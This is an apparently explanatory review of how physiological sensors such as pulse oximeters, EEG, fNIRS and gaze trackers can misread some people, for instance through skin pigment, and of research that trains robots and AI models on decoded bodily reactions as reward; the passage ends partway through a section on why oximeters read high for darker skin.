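# Sensor bias in bodily signals and whose reactions shape an AI's reward

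## Bodily sensors, measures of skin tone, and the path from reaction to reward

Bodily sensors, such as pulse oximeters, smartwatches, brain-recording caps and eye trackers, estimate something inside a person from signals measured at the surface of the body. Most measure their target indirectly. A pulse oximeter, the clip that hospital staff put on a patient's finger, measures light and uses it to estimate oxygen in the blood. Depending on the sensor, a person's skin, hair, eyes, age or health can affect the estimate, so the same device can be accurate for one person and wrong for another. Sensor bias is the part of the error that differs systematically between people. It matters in medicine because staff use the readings to decide how to treat patients. It also matters for a small line of AI research that trains systems on feedback from people's bodily reactions rather than their stated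 opinions.

### How the sensors obtain a reading

Photoplethysmography, or PPG, is the simplest of the light-based methods and the usual one in smartwatches. A small lamp shines into the skin, and a detector beside it (or on the far side of a fingertip) records how much light comes out. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries, and this blood absorbs light, so the detector's signal dips. Other tissue and the blood in the veins absorb far more light than this extra blood does, but they absorb it steadily. The signal therefore has a large constant part and a small pulsing part, as *An Overview of the Sensors for Heart Rate Monitoring* explains.

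A pulse oximeter uses two colours of light, red at about 660 nanometres and infrared at about 940. Oxygenated blood absorbs more infrared and less red than deoxygenated blood. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, then divides the red result by the infrared one. *Development and Metrological Characterization of Low-Cost Wearable Pulse Oximeter* bases the oxygen reading on this "ratio of ratios". The first division cancels anything that dims both parts equally, such as a weak lamp. To convert the ratio into a percentage, the device uses a calibration curve that the manufacturer made by comparing ratios with blood samples from volunteers. That percentage, SpO2, is an estimate of SaO2, the saturation that a laboratory analyser measures in arterial blood.

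Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) applies the idea to the head. A source on the scalp sends red and near-infrared light through the skin and skull, and a detector some distance away collects the light that scatters back from the outer brain. When part of the brain becomes more active, oxygen-rich blood flows in and changes the balance of red and near-infrared light that returns. According to *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* (2023), the standard calculation assumes that light travels the same distance in every user and leaves out melanin, the skin's brown pigment. Common fNIRS set-ups report change from a starting level rather than an absolute value, so a constant error should do less harm than in an oximeter.

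Electrical sensors need good contact with the skin. For electroencephalography (EEG), a technician places electrodes on the scalp, usually with a conductive gel, and an amplifier records the voltage differences of a few millionths of a volt that arise when large groups of neurons fire together. The response to a single event is hard to distinguish from the brain's ongoing activity, so researchers average many repetitions or train software to detect the pattern. One such pattern is the error-related potential, which appears a fraction of a second after a person notices a mistake. Skin conductance is a cruder signal, measured by applying a small voltage across two electrodes on the fingers or palm and recording how easily current passes. Arousal, pleasant or unpleasant, makes people sweat, and sweat conducts electricity, so conductance rises a second or more after the event that caused it.

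Cameras can take measurements without touching the body. An eye tracker typically lights the eye with infrared and films it, and software locates the pupil and the lamp's bright reflection on the cornea. Their relative position shifts as the eye turns. The user first looks at a few known points so that the software can match these relative positions to places on the screen. A camera can also measure a pulse from ordinary video of a face, because blood changes the skin's colour very slightly with each beat. Software averages many pixels and searches for a rhythm in the range of heart rates. This is PPG at a distance, often using the room's lighting instead of the sensor's own lamp.

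### Reward, policy and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The rule the trained system uses to choose actions is called the policy. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers estimate one from people's judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

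Suppose a robot arm can pass a cup quickly or slowly. A hundred people each watch both passes and press a button for the one they prefer, and 90 choose the slow pass. Under the usual model, the probability of preferring slow to fast is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the reward for slow minus the reward for fast. A probability of 0.9 gives d = ln(90/10), about 2.2, so training moves the policy towards the slow pass. If a different hundred people watched the same robot and only 40 chose the slow pass, d would be about −0.4 and training would favour the fast pass.

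Now suppose the developers read the audience's bodily signals instead of having viewers press a button. The arm swings too close to a viewer's face. She notices the mistake, and her brain produces an error-related potential, which electrodes record as a small change in voltage. A quality filter, which may be software or a researcher's rule, removes the recording if an electrode lost contact or she moved too much. If the recording passes, a decoder, a model that turns recordings into judgements, gives a probability of 0.8 that she saw an error. The developers convert this into a reward of −0.8. Her reaction affects the policy only through this reward, which training uses to make the policy slightly less likely to swing the arm that way again.

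### Ways to misread a person

Imagine two viewers, Ruth and Owen, who watch the same arm make one calm pass and one near miss. Both feel exactly the same: 4 on some scale of alarm at the calm pass, 8 at the near miss. Ruth's sensor reads 4 and 8. The decoder reports alarm whenever a reading exceeds 6, so it judges Ruth correctly both times. For Owen, a simple model of the reading is

reading = offset + gain × true reaction + noise

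An **offset** shifts all his readings by the same amount. With an offset of −3, his readings are 1 and 5, and the decoder never reports alarm. The readings still jump by 4 between the passes, so a decoder that subtracted each viewer's own calm reading would detect the change.

**Noise** is random error that averages to zero. If Owen's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 4, his long-run averages are right, but a single calm pass will read higher than a single near miss about one time in four. If sixteen readings of each are averaged, the calm passes will read higher less than one time in a hundred.

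**Gain** is how much the reading changes when the reaction changes by a given amount. At a gain of one half, Owen's jump shrinks from 4 to 2, and subtracting his calm reading does not restore it. According to the fNIRS article, melanin may have a similar effect, with darker skin making a change in brain oxygen look smaller than it is, but nobody had yet measured how large the effect might be.

Accuracy figures often combine offset and noise. The standard figure for oximeters is the root mean square of the difference between SpO2 and SaO2. An oximeter that always reads 2 points high scores 2, and so does one whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The figure can also hide a group for whom the device reads high, because it is pooled over everybody. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the third edition of the international standard for pulse oximeters, lowers the permitted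 value and separately requires manufacturers to determine "differential bias", meaning how much a person's average error depends on factors including skin pigment.

**Exclusion** is the loss of a person's data. If Owen's electrodes never make contact, or the filter rejects his recording, the reward is computed as if Ruth had watched alone. Exclusion can make a device look more accurate than it is, because the people it reads worst drop out of the average. For that reason, the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) asks manufacturers to keep every enrolled participant in the analysis, even those with incomplete data, and to report how many pairs of readings are incomplete. *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation* likewise counts expected, successful, missing and excluded readings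 separately for each device.

The last failure is **an accurate reading with a different meaning**, which can happen even when the sensor has no fault. Owen's pulse may rise as much as Ruth's at the near miss because he is thrilled rather than alarmed. A decoder that learned from people like Ruth would label his reaction as alarm. Or he may be as alarmed as she is, but his pulse hardly moves because he takes a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Even the raw light signal has several causes. *Optical Biosensors* lists breathing and the regulation of body temperature among the things associated with its steady part.

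The effect of all this on a learned reward depends on each person's influence, meaning how much the reward would change if only that person's true reactions changed. Suppose Owen's reaction to the near miss falls from 8 to 4. If his data are excluded, the reward does not change, so his influence is zero. His influence is also zero with the offset of −3 and the fixed threshold, even though his data are included and look complete. If the calm reading is subtracted, the same sensor gives him as much influence as Ruth. If he was thrilled, his influence may be large but in the wrong direction, because the decoder will score the near miss higher the less he enjoys it.

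### How studies record skin tone

Researchers must record skin pigment to find out whether it causes any of these failures, but the methods for doing so give results that differ more than one might expect.

The individual typology angle, or ITA, is the most physical of the common measures. An instrument shines light on the skin and measures its lightness L, from 0 to 100, and its yellowness b. The formula is ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b), in degrees. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an ITA of 45° (light), while skin with L = 35 and the same b has an ITA of −45° (dark). The conventional boundary for "dark" is −30°. Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, measured 789 adults in San Francisco and argue that this boundary is too light. It derives from work on the sun-protected backs of mostly light-skinned volunteers.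 In the San Francisco sample, people below −30° ranged down to about −76°, and nearly half of them were below −50°. The team proposes a further category, "very dark", for skin below −50°.

ITA also depends on where the instrument touches, and it can depend on which instrument is used. Lipnick and colleagues counted 13.6% of people as dark at the forehead, 5.1% at the inner upper arm and 0.7% on the palm side of the fingertip. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured 52 foreheads with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. The two agreed well on who was darker than whom (a correlation of 0.91), but the Nix gave angles about 36° lower on average. One participant who reported very light skin came out as dark. The offset probably comes from the Nix, since earlier users had also found that it read dark, and Lipnick's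 team saw no difference between the Delfin and a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer in 262 people. But Sooriyaarachchi's team tested only one unit of each device, and no gold standard exists to settle which is right.

The choice of instrument can affect whether a study meets the FDA draft's standard, under which at least one participant in eight should have an ITA of −50° or below. Among the 52 Canadians, the Nix measured nine people in that range, which is enough to pass, while the Delfin measured two, which is too few. The draft is not yet in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027.

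Visual scales are cheaper. On the Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google, a rater picks the closest of ten printed shades. The scale covers a wide range of lightness but needs accurate printing, and Weir, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) report in *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* that the choice of shade varies with geographic region. Doctors devised the older Fitzpatrick type for treatment with ultraviolet light, not as a colour scale. It sorts people from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns, tans deeply); types V and VI were added later.

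Researchers disagree about how badly Fitzpatrick types track skin colour. Weir's team calls the correlation with objective measurements poor. In *Reply*, researchers who had tested wearable heart-rate sensors defend visual scales, objecting that much of the evidence cited for a poor correlation goes back to one study of 43 Thai volunteers. Sooriyaarachchi's team found a strong correlation, −0.88, between self-reported type and ITA from the Delfin, though they had recruited people from both ends of the scale, which tends to raise a correlation. The types seem good enough to rank people by skin colour, but the steps between them are not equal, and they work badly as a cut-off. In the San Francisco sample, where raters matched foreheads to a coloured version of the scale, only 51% of the people in types V and VI had an ITA below −30°.

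Many studies use none of these and go by race. Of 23 pulse oximetry studies in the review *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 19 classified pigment by race, ethnicity or both, and four by skin tone. The reason is practical. Hospitals do not routinely measure pigment, as *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* points out, so anyone who works from old medical records has only the race field. The San Francisco figures give an idea of the cost:

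| Rule for counting a person as "dark" | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| ITA below −50° | 7% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| Monk scale, three darkest shades | 16% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| Fitzpatrick type V or VI, by colour chart | 26% |

Every racial category contained a wide range of skin tones, and the Monk shades of Black and white participants overlapped considerably. A study that compares the two groups therefore includes lighter and darker skin in both, which would tend to obscure any effect of pigment. Race is also associated with non-optical factors, such as differences in illness or care, that could widen or hide a gap. Such a study can still show that Black patients get worse readings, but it cannot show that melanin is the cause. Weir and colleagues advise researchers to balance their samples by both race and skin tone, because either can cause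 a disparity.

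## AI systems trained on brain, pulse, face and gaze signals

Researchers have trained robots and simulated vehicles on people's reactions, decoded from brain, pulse and face signals, and a few groups have begun trying brain and gaze signals with language models. These are small research demonstrations. The best documented had four to 27 participants, and most of the training took place in simulation.

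The experiments use the signal at different points in learning, which affects how much harm a misread reaction can do. In some, the decoded reaction is the reward. In others, it only influences what a robot tries first, or it trains a network to predict a person's reactions so that nobody has to wear a sensor while the robot learns.

### Error signals from the brain

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues in Bremen made the most direct use of a bodily signal. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), they taught a robot arm the meaning of three hand gestures with error-related potentials as the only reward. A person made the gesture for left, right or forward, and the robot chose one of three movements. The reward was 0 if the decoder found an error-related potential in the EEG after the movement began, and 1 if it didn't. Before this training, the team gave the robot a few examples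 of each gesture with simulated, perfect feedback.

To calibrate the decoder, each person watched preprogrammed movements, about one in nine of them wrong. Seven people then used gestures to control a simulated arm, and the decoder reached a balanced accuracy of 91%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of robot errors that the decoder caught and the share of correct movements that it passed as correct, so guessing gives about 50%. Individual results ranged from 84% to 99%. With a real arm, balanced accuracy was 90%, and individual results ranged from 73% to 98%. Nine people took part in the real-arm study, but the team dropped two. A loose cable interrupted one person's hand tracking, and the other moved so much during a break that the EEG cap slid backwards and the electrodes lost good contact.

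The robot generally kept making mistakes for longer when the decoder was less accurate for its user. Missed errors harmed learning more than false alarms did. When the decoder misses an error, the robot receives a reward of 1 for a wrong movement, and the learning rule credits that movement. A false alarm gives 0 for a correct movement, which only weakens the credit the movement already has. With the real arm, the two people whose errors the decoder missed most often had the worst-performing robots. In simulation, one person's EEG set off many false alarms, yet that person's robot made few mistakes. Under this design, a person with a weak error response would do worse than a person whose ordinary EEG often looks like an error, even if the decoder's balanced accuracy were the same for both.

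*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave the signal a more limited role. A simulated robot had to cross a room without hitting anything. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for any other step. A robot that moves at random almost never reaches the goal, so it has little to learn from. Seven people each watched the robot for 25 minutes while a decoder labelled its moves as right or wrong, and the software learned a rough policy from about 1,000 of these labels. In the main training, the robot followed this policy in most episodes at first, then gradually less often, until it was learning from the points alone.

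This worked for the five people whose decoders were between 60% and 67% accurate. For the other two, at 56% and 57%, the rough policy was too poor to help. Tests with simulated feedback also suggested that about 60% was enough. A few percentage points of accuracy may therefore determine whether a person helps the robot at all. Akinola and colleagues suggest that the two people may have been bored or may have different brain responses, but they report no participant traits that could help explain the difference. Misreading a person could slow or prevent this robot's learning but could not change its goal, because the final policy still depended on the points.

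*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses a person's EEG signals to give a robot a graded reward. The reward is 1 minus the decoder's probability that the person saw an error, combined with the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. In the test, a simulated arm had to pick up a can on a cluttered table and move it. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG reward, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and none with only the ordinary rewards and penalties. The paper calls the first two results comparable, which may be right, but success varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 39 and 45 percentage points) that the comparison is weak.

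During training, Kim, Shin and Lee replayed EEG from an older public dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a different robot make mistakes. Because nobody watched the simulated arm, the recordings cannot show how close people think it should come to a cereal box. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a decoder with realistic errors can still guide learning. Decoder accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, and the signal also helped for people with weaker decoders.

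They also tested three weightings of the decoded signal in the reward, and the heaviest gave the best results. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, 2025) tested the weighting again on a simulated arm with seven joints. EEG feedback sped up learning, but whether it also raised the final success rate depended on the weight. A heavier weight increases both the benefit of accurate feedback and the harm from a misread signal.

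In these EEG experiments, each robot learned from one person's feedback at a time. If the decoder reads someone's signals badly, that person gets a worse robot, but other people's signals don't outweigh theirs. When developers combine many people's signals into a single reward, the people whose signals are easy to decode can also shape what the robot does for everyone else.

### Predicting a reaction instead of recording it

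Kim, Shin and Lee trained each policy for 150,000 time steps, far more than a person could reasonably watch. Researchers can instead record people briefly and train a network to predict their reactions from what they saw. The network can then supply a reward throughout training.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, did this with the pulse. Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with an optical sensor on one finger. When a person is startled or anxious, the body sends less blood to the fingers, and each pulse wave becomes smaller. The network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view. It gave low values to scenes such as a tight turn close to a wall. A simulated car then learned to drive with this reward:

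reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

λ sets the weight of the task relative to the driver's predicted calm. Suppose a fast line past a wall earns 0.8 for speed and has a predicted pulse size of 0.2, while a slower, wider line earns 0.5 and has a predicted pulse size of 0.7. At λ = 0.25 the slower line scores 0.65 and the fast one 0.35. At λ = 0.75 the fast line scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. In the experiments, middle values such as 0.25 worked best. At low values the car avoided collisions but hardly went anywhere. The pulse network gave better results than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so it had probably learned more than distance.

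All the training results that McDuff and Kapoor show come from one driver's network. He was a 31-year-old man, and his network was the least accurate of the four individual ones, with a typical error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the others. They report that the other networks gave similar training results, but four people are too few to show much about whether the method works equally well for different kinds of driver.

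They also rescaled each driver's pulse sizes to run from 0 to 1. This should remove a constant offset and make up for a low gain, but it does not remove noise. If a driver's true changes are small compared with the random ones, rescaling enlarges both.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) applies the same idea to EEG. A network predicts the probability of a brain response from images of the driving scene, and that probability becomes part of an autonomous vehicle's reward. The method needs no EEG while the vehicle learns, which makes training much cheaper. However, any mistake in the original recordings can carry over into every later training run, because there are no new reactions to correct it.

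### Faces

For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger, lost $1 at a roadblock and lost $5 when it hit a parked car, and the viewers' pay rose and fell with its earnings. The viewers knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a robot might learn from them. Software measured their facial movements and head pose, and a network learned to infer from these which of the three events had happened.

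The network ranked the events better than chance on episodes held back from training. The team then tested it live on ten people. As each person watched, the system used their face to update its estimate of what each object was worth, and the taxi changed its policy to match. The taxi earned more than a randomly acting one would in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the system ended up favouring a reward that led to the best behaviour. This is encouraging because the network had no earlier data from these people, but Cui and colleagues call the test preliminary.

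The viewers' faces were hard to read. Six of the researchers tried to rank the events from the faces, with the objects on the map disguised, and only one did significantly better than chance. Smiles were common but did not reliably indicate either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval.

The 17 participants were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20. Cui and colleagues warn that the network may work less well for groups who are poorly represented in its training data. They suggest that training on each user could reduce the problem, but they did not test this.

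### Gaze and language models

People usually give feedback on language models by choosing the better of two answers, and these choices train a reward model, a network that scores answers. People's eye movements as they read might give the reward model more information than the choices alone.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added gaze features, such as the time readers spend on each word, to a reward model and measured how often it gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred. With one base model, the best versions raised this share from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. The paper reports gains of more than 10%, which are relative to the starting accuracy. In percentage points, these two gains are 6 and 9.

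Two existing networks, trained on recordings of other people reading English, generated the gaze features from the text. No eye tracker recorded the people who judged the answers. Because the features depend only on the words, they cannot reflect how any particular judge reacted to an answer. The result suggests that information about how people typically read helps a reward model, but it does not show that a reward model can learn from the gaze of the people it is supposed to serve. The paper asserts that eye tracking "does not suffer from human biases", but also cautions that gaze-prediction networks reflect their training data. The caution seems better founded, since the recorded readers are used to represent everybody.

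Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues did not tune a language model with their reward model. They describe earlier work by Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) that came closer. It used eye tracking to build a preference dataset for tuning a model to write with a chosen sentiment. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, later recorded the real gaze of 24 people as they judged language-model answers. Reading patterns differed between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. The team presents the dataset as a promising resource for tuning and does not claim to have tested it for that purpose.

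Work from 2026 has moved towards EEG. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether decoders developed in controlled tasks still work while a person talks with an AI. The research aims to train the AI on the results, but the experiment does not include this step. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that estimates from EEG whether a user is satisfied with a generated image and uses the estimate to guide further generation. The intended users include people who cannot easily type or speak, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

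Neither of these projects retrains a model on bodily signals. In the image system, a misreading affects what one user gets in that session. If the same misreading entered a reward, training could build it into the policy, and it would then affect people who were never recorded.

### Brain blood flow at Tufts University

The clearest figures on how well a decoder works on new people come from a group at Tufts University that uses fNIRS. Hair and pigmented skin can weaken the fNIRS signal, but the group's headband sits on the forehead and avoids most of the hair. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the group's experiment, with 25 people recruited through flyers in a university setting and online.

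*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes a study in which 25 participants, aged 19 to 27, watched or controlled a robot arm, a simulated lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, the software performed well at first, then switched to performing badly at a random moment. The researchers labelled everything after the switch in that attempt as bad. They then trained decoders to predict the label from stretches of brain recording that usually lasted 5 to 7 seconds, about as long as blood flow takes to respond to brain activity.

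They scored the decoders with F1, which combines how many of the bad stretches a decoder finds with how many of its alarms are right. A perfect decoder scores 1, and guessing scores 0.50 here. The table gives the results for the simplest decision, good or bad:

| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
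| Robot arm, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The decoders performed about as well as guessing on new people. Calibrating them with further training on 20% of the new person's data raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.55, closing a little over a third of the gap to the average for people in the training data. The reported improvement is nearly 17%, but the averages in the paper's table give about 13%. The calibrated decoders did slightly better than chance in every task.

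The scores for people in the training data may be somewhat too high. A new stretch of recording began every one or two seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If some neighbours went into training and others into testing, a decoder could score well partly because it had trained on almost the same data. The paper reports only a 60–20–20 split between training, testing and validation. The overlap could also help to explain why models that predicted exactly how bad an action was did much worse on new people. They explained about 80% of the variation for people in the training data, but at best about 1% for new people before calibration and 23% after it. Real differences between brains, or in how the headband sat, could also produce such a drop.

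The paper reports age and sex (14 women and 11 men) but not skin tone or hair, and it does not break down the decoder's performance by any trait. Readers therefore can't tell whether the decoder failed more often for people with darker skin or for any other group.

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then used the decoders to train a simulated arm. They used the robot recordings of 21 people (11 women and 10 men) from the same dataset. They trained the decoders on all available participants together, so the experiment did not test how the arm would learn from someone new.

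The learning program keeps a memory of past steps and studies them repeatedly. From these it estimates Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward that the program expects if the arm takes a certain action in a certain situation, and the policy favours actions with high Q-values. The team tried adding the decoder's output to the reward, to the Q-value, and to the priority that decides how often the program returns to a step. The rule was the same each time:

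new value = β × (old value + confidence × typical value for the decoded class)

Suppose good actions have an average Q-value of 5, bad ones have an average of 1, and the arm's latest action has a value of 3. With β set to 1, if the decoder classifies the action as good with 80% confidence, its value rises to 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. If the decoder classifies it as bad with the same confidence, the value rises only to 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. The arm is therefore more likely to repeat the action if it was classified as good.

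Changing the Q-values helped most, alone or combined with the other two changes. Changing the priorities helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference. The paper suggests that Q-values work best because they influence the policy most directly. The rule itself may also explain why changing the reward did so little. In many tasks of this kind, nearly every step earns the same reward, so the typical reward for good and bad actions would be almost equal, and the decoder's output would hardly change the result.

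The finding does not show that reward is generally the wrong place for a brain signal. The Tufts team regards its result as consistent with that of Kim, Shin and Lee, but Kim, Shin and Lee's EEG reward raised late success from 0% to 39%. The comparison systems differed. The Tufts arm could learn the task without any brain signal, and it already used a method that lets a program learn from failed attempts by treating the place it reached as the goal.

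To check that the gains came from the brain signal, the team randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs between "good" and "bad". As they flipped more of them, the gains from changing Q-values shrank towards the level of an arm without the signal. This is good evidence that the signal contributed, but the signal may not account for the whole gain. Flipping a yes-or-no output half the time makes it random, yet at that setting the arm still did about as well as it did with a three-level decoder, which beat the arm without the signal in most of the watching conditions. Some of the benefit may have come from the way the rule shifts Q-values regardless of which class the decoder picks.

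Random flips are also a mild test in one respect, because they affect everyone's recordings equally, whereas a poor sensor fit could make the decoder repeatedly wrong about the same person.

### Who took part

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | Signal | People | Traits reported | Where the signal enters learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues | EEG | 7 in simulation, 7 with a real robot (2 in both) | Age, sex, handedness, eyesight | It is the whole reward |
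| Akinola and colleagues | EEG | 7 | None | Early choice of actions |
| Kim, Shin and Lee | EEG, replayed | 12 | None | Part of the reward |
| McDuff and Kapoor | Finger pulse | 4 | Age, sex, driving experience | A prediction of it is part of the reward |
| Cui and colleagues | Video of the face | 17, then 10 in a live test | Age, sex, experience with AI (for the 17) | Estimate of the reward |
| Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues | Gaze, predicted from text | No new recordings | Not applicable | Reward model, not yet used for tuning |
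| Santaniello, Russell and colleagues | fNIRS | 25 | Age, sex | None, decoder only |
| Santaniello, Brower and colleagues | fNIRS, same dataset | 21 | Age, sex | Q-values, priorities and reward |

None of these papers describes the participants' skin tone or hair, an omission that matters more for some signals than for others. Skin pigment could plausibly affect the two light-based signals, the finger pulse and fNIRS, while hair is the more likely obstacle for EEG. In the papers that give ages, participants are mostly in their late teens, twenties or thirties.

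The samples would also be too small to reveal much about groups even if the researchers had recorded these traits. In the study by Akinola and colleagues, decoders worked poorly for two of seven people, and any trait those two shared could easily be a coincidence. These experiments can show that decoders work better for some people than for others, but not why.

### Good actions and preferred actions

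A decoder learns to predict its labels. In the Tufts experiments, the labels rated the agent's actions, based either on whether the agent was playing well at that moment or on how far its action was from what ten well-trained policies would have done. The labels were not based on the viewer's opinion of the action.

Suppose a robot arm takes the most efficient path to a cube and passes close to a viewer, who dislikes it. The label is "good" because the path is efficient, so the decoder is trained to output "good" from a recording of her discomfort. If it outputs "bad", which matches her reaction, its F1 score goes down.

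A perfect score would mean that the decoder's output always matched the well-trained policies, which the developers already had. This is a reasonable first test of whether brain recordings contain usable information, but it does not show that a robot can learn what a particular person wants. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues acknowledge that they assume viewers' judgments of actions roughly match a near-optimal policy, and they suggest that future labels should capture preferences more directly.

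These labels also make it harder to detect sensor bias. A decoder may score badly for someone because the headband gets little light from her brain, or because she has unusual tastes and the decoder reads them correctly. If developers removed everyone with a low score, they would lose both the people the sensor reads badly and some of the people who disagree with the standard policy.

A decoder might also succeed without detecting any judgement by the viewer. In the worst robot episodes, the arm moved abruptly and sometimes dropped or threw the block. The decoder could tell these episodes from good ones using only the brain's response to sudden movement, even if the viewer did not care whether the task succeeded.

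Other teams came closer to measuring preference. Cui and colleagues paid viewers according to the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to want the outcomes labeled good. In the real-robot study by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, people chose their own gestures, so an error-related potential could reflect a mismatch between what the robot did and what that person had just asked for. This is a real preference, though a simple one about whether the robot obeyed. McDuff and Kapoor needed no labels for good and bad driving, but they had to decide themselves that the car should seek scenes associated with a calm pulse.

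A more direct test would use actions that are equally successful but that people like to different degrees. For example, some viewers might prefer a robot to hand over a cup quickly, and others slowly. If a decoder detects preference, robots trained on the two groups' signals should learn different policies. None of the experiments in the table included such a test.

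## Why skin pigment shifts a blood-oxygen reading

Many studies of patients have found that pulse oximeters tend to read too high for people with darker skin, especially when their oxygen is low. Researchers understand this error better than any other offset that skin pigment may cause, though they still disagree about parts of the physics. The error is surprising at first because the device's calculation should remove the effect of pigment.

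### From light to a percentage

Suppose the detector receives about 1,000 units of red light through a finger, and each heartbeat changes that level by 10 units. For infrared, the steady level is also 1,000 and the pulse is 20. The oximeter computes

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared) = (10 / 1,000) / (20 / 1,000) = 0.5

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached, so R rises as oxygen falls.

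Physics alone does not give an exact conversion from R to oxygen. Blaney, Sassaroli and Fantini (2024), in *Critical analysis of the relationship between arterial saturation and the ratio-of-ratios*, derive the formula and show that it depends on how far each colour travels through the pulsing arteries, which they know of no definitive way to measure. Manufacturers therefore rely on the calibration curve, which they fit to blood samples from healthy volunteers who breathe air with less and less oxygen. One widely used version, from a Texas Instruments reference design, is a straight line:

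SpO2 = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5%, and an R of 1 gives 85%. The reading falls as R rises, so anything that makes R too small makes the reading too high. An error of 0.04 in R shifts the reading by one percentage point.

### Why pigment should cancel out

Adding a layer of pigment that lets through 20% of the red light and 50% of the infrared reduces the steady red level to 200 and its pulse to 2, and the steady infrared level to 500 and its pulse to 10. The red pulse is still 1% of its steady level and the infrared pulse is still 2%, so R is still 0.5. The layer can dim red far more than infrared without changing the reading, provided it dims the pulsing and steady parts of each colour by the same factor.

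*Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* (Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues, 2024) checked this on real home and hospital oximeters. The researchers took the devices apart and sent an artificial pulse of light to the detectors through filters made with synthetic melanin. No filter made a device read too high. With the darkest filter, two Masimo set-ups gave no reading at all, which excludes the wearer rather than shifting the reading.

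However, this test used no blood. The simulator made its pulse by brightening and dimming its lamps, which should change every wavelength in the beam by about the same percentage. In a finger, the pulse comes from blood, which absorbs some wavelengths more than others. The experiment is good evidence that dimming alone does not produce the offset, but it could not have detected an error that depends on the mix of wavelengths passing through the blood.

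### A red lamp emits many shades of red

Most oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), and a "660-nanometre" LED emits a band of wavelengths around 660. The band is roughly 20 to 50 nanometres wide at half its peak brightness (Blaney and Fantini, 2026, *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*). Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the red light that gets through has a longer average wavelength. The absorption of oxygen-free haemoglobin drops steeply as wavelength increases here, so missing oxygen has less effect on how much of the shifted light is absorbed. The infrared light may shift too, but this matters much less because haemoglobin's absorption is fairly flat at those wavelengths.

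Suppose a red lamp emits only two wavelengths, 650 and 670 nanometres, and 500 units of light reach the detector at each. The blood is low in oxygen, and each pulse removes 2.4% of the light at 650 nanometres and 1.6% at 670. The red pulse is then 12 + 8 = 20 units out of 1,000, or 2%. If the infrared pulse is also 2%, R is 1 and the oximeter shows 85%.

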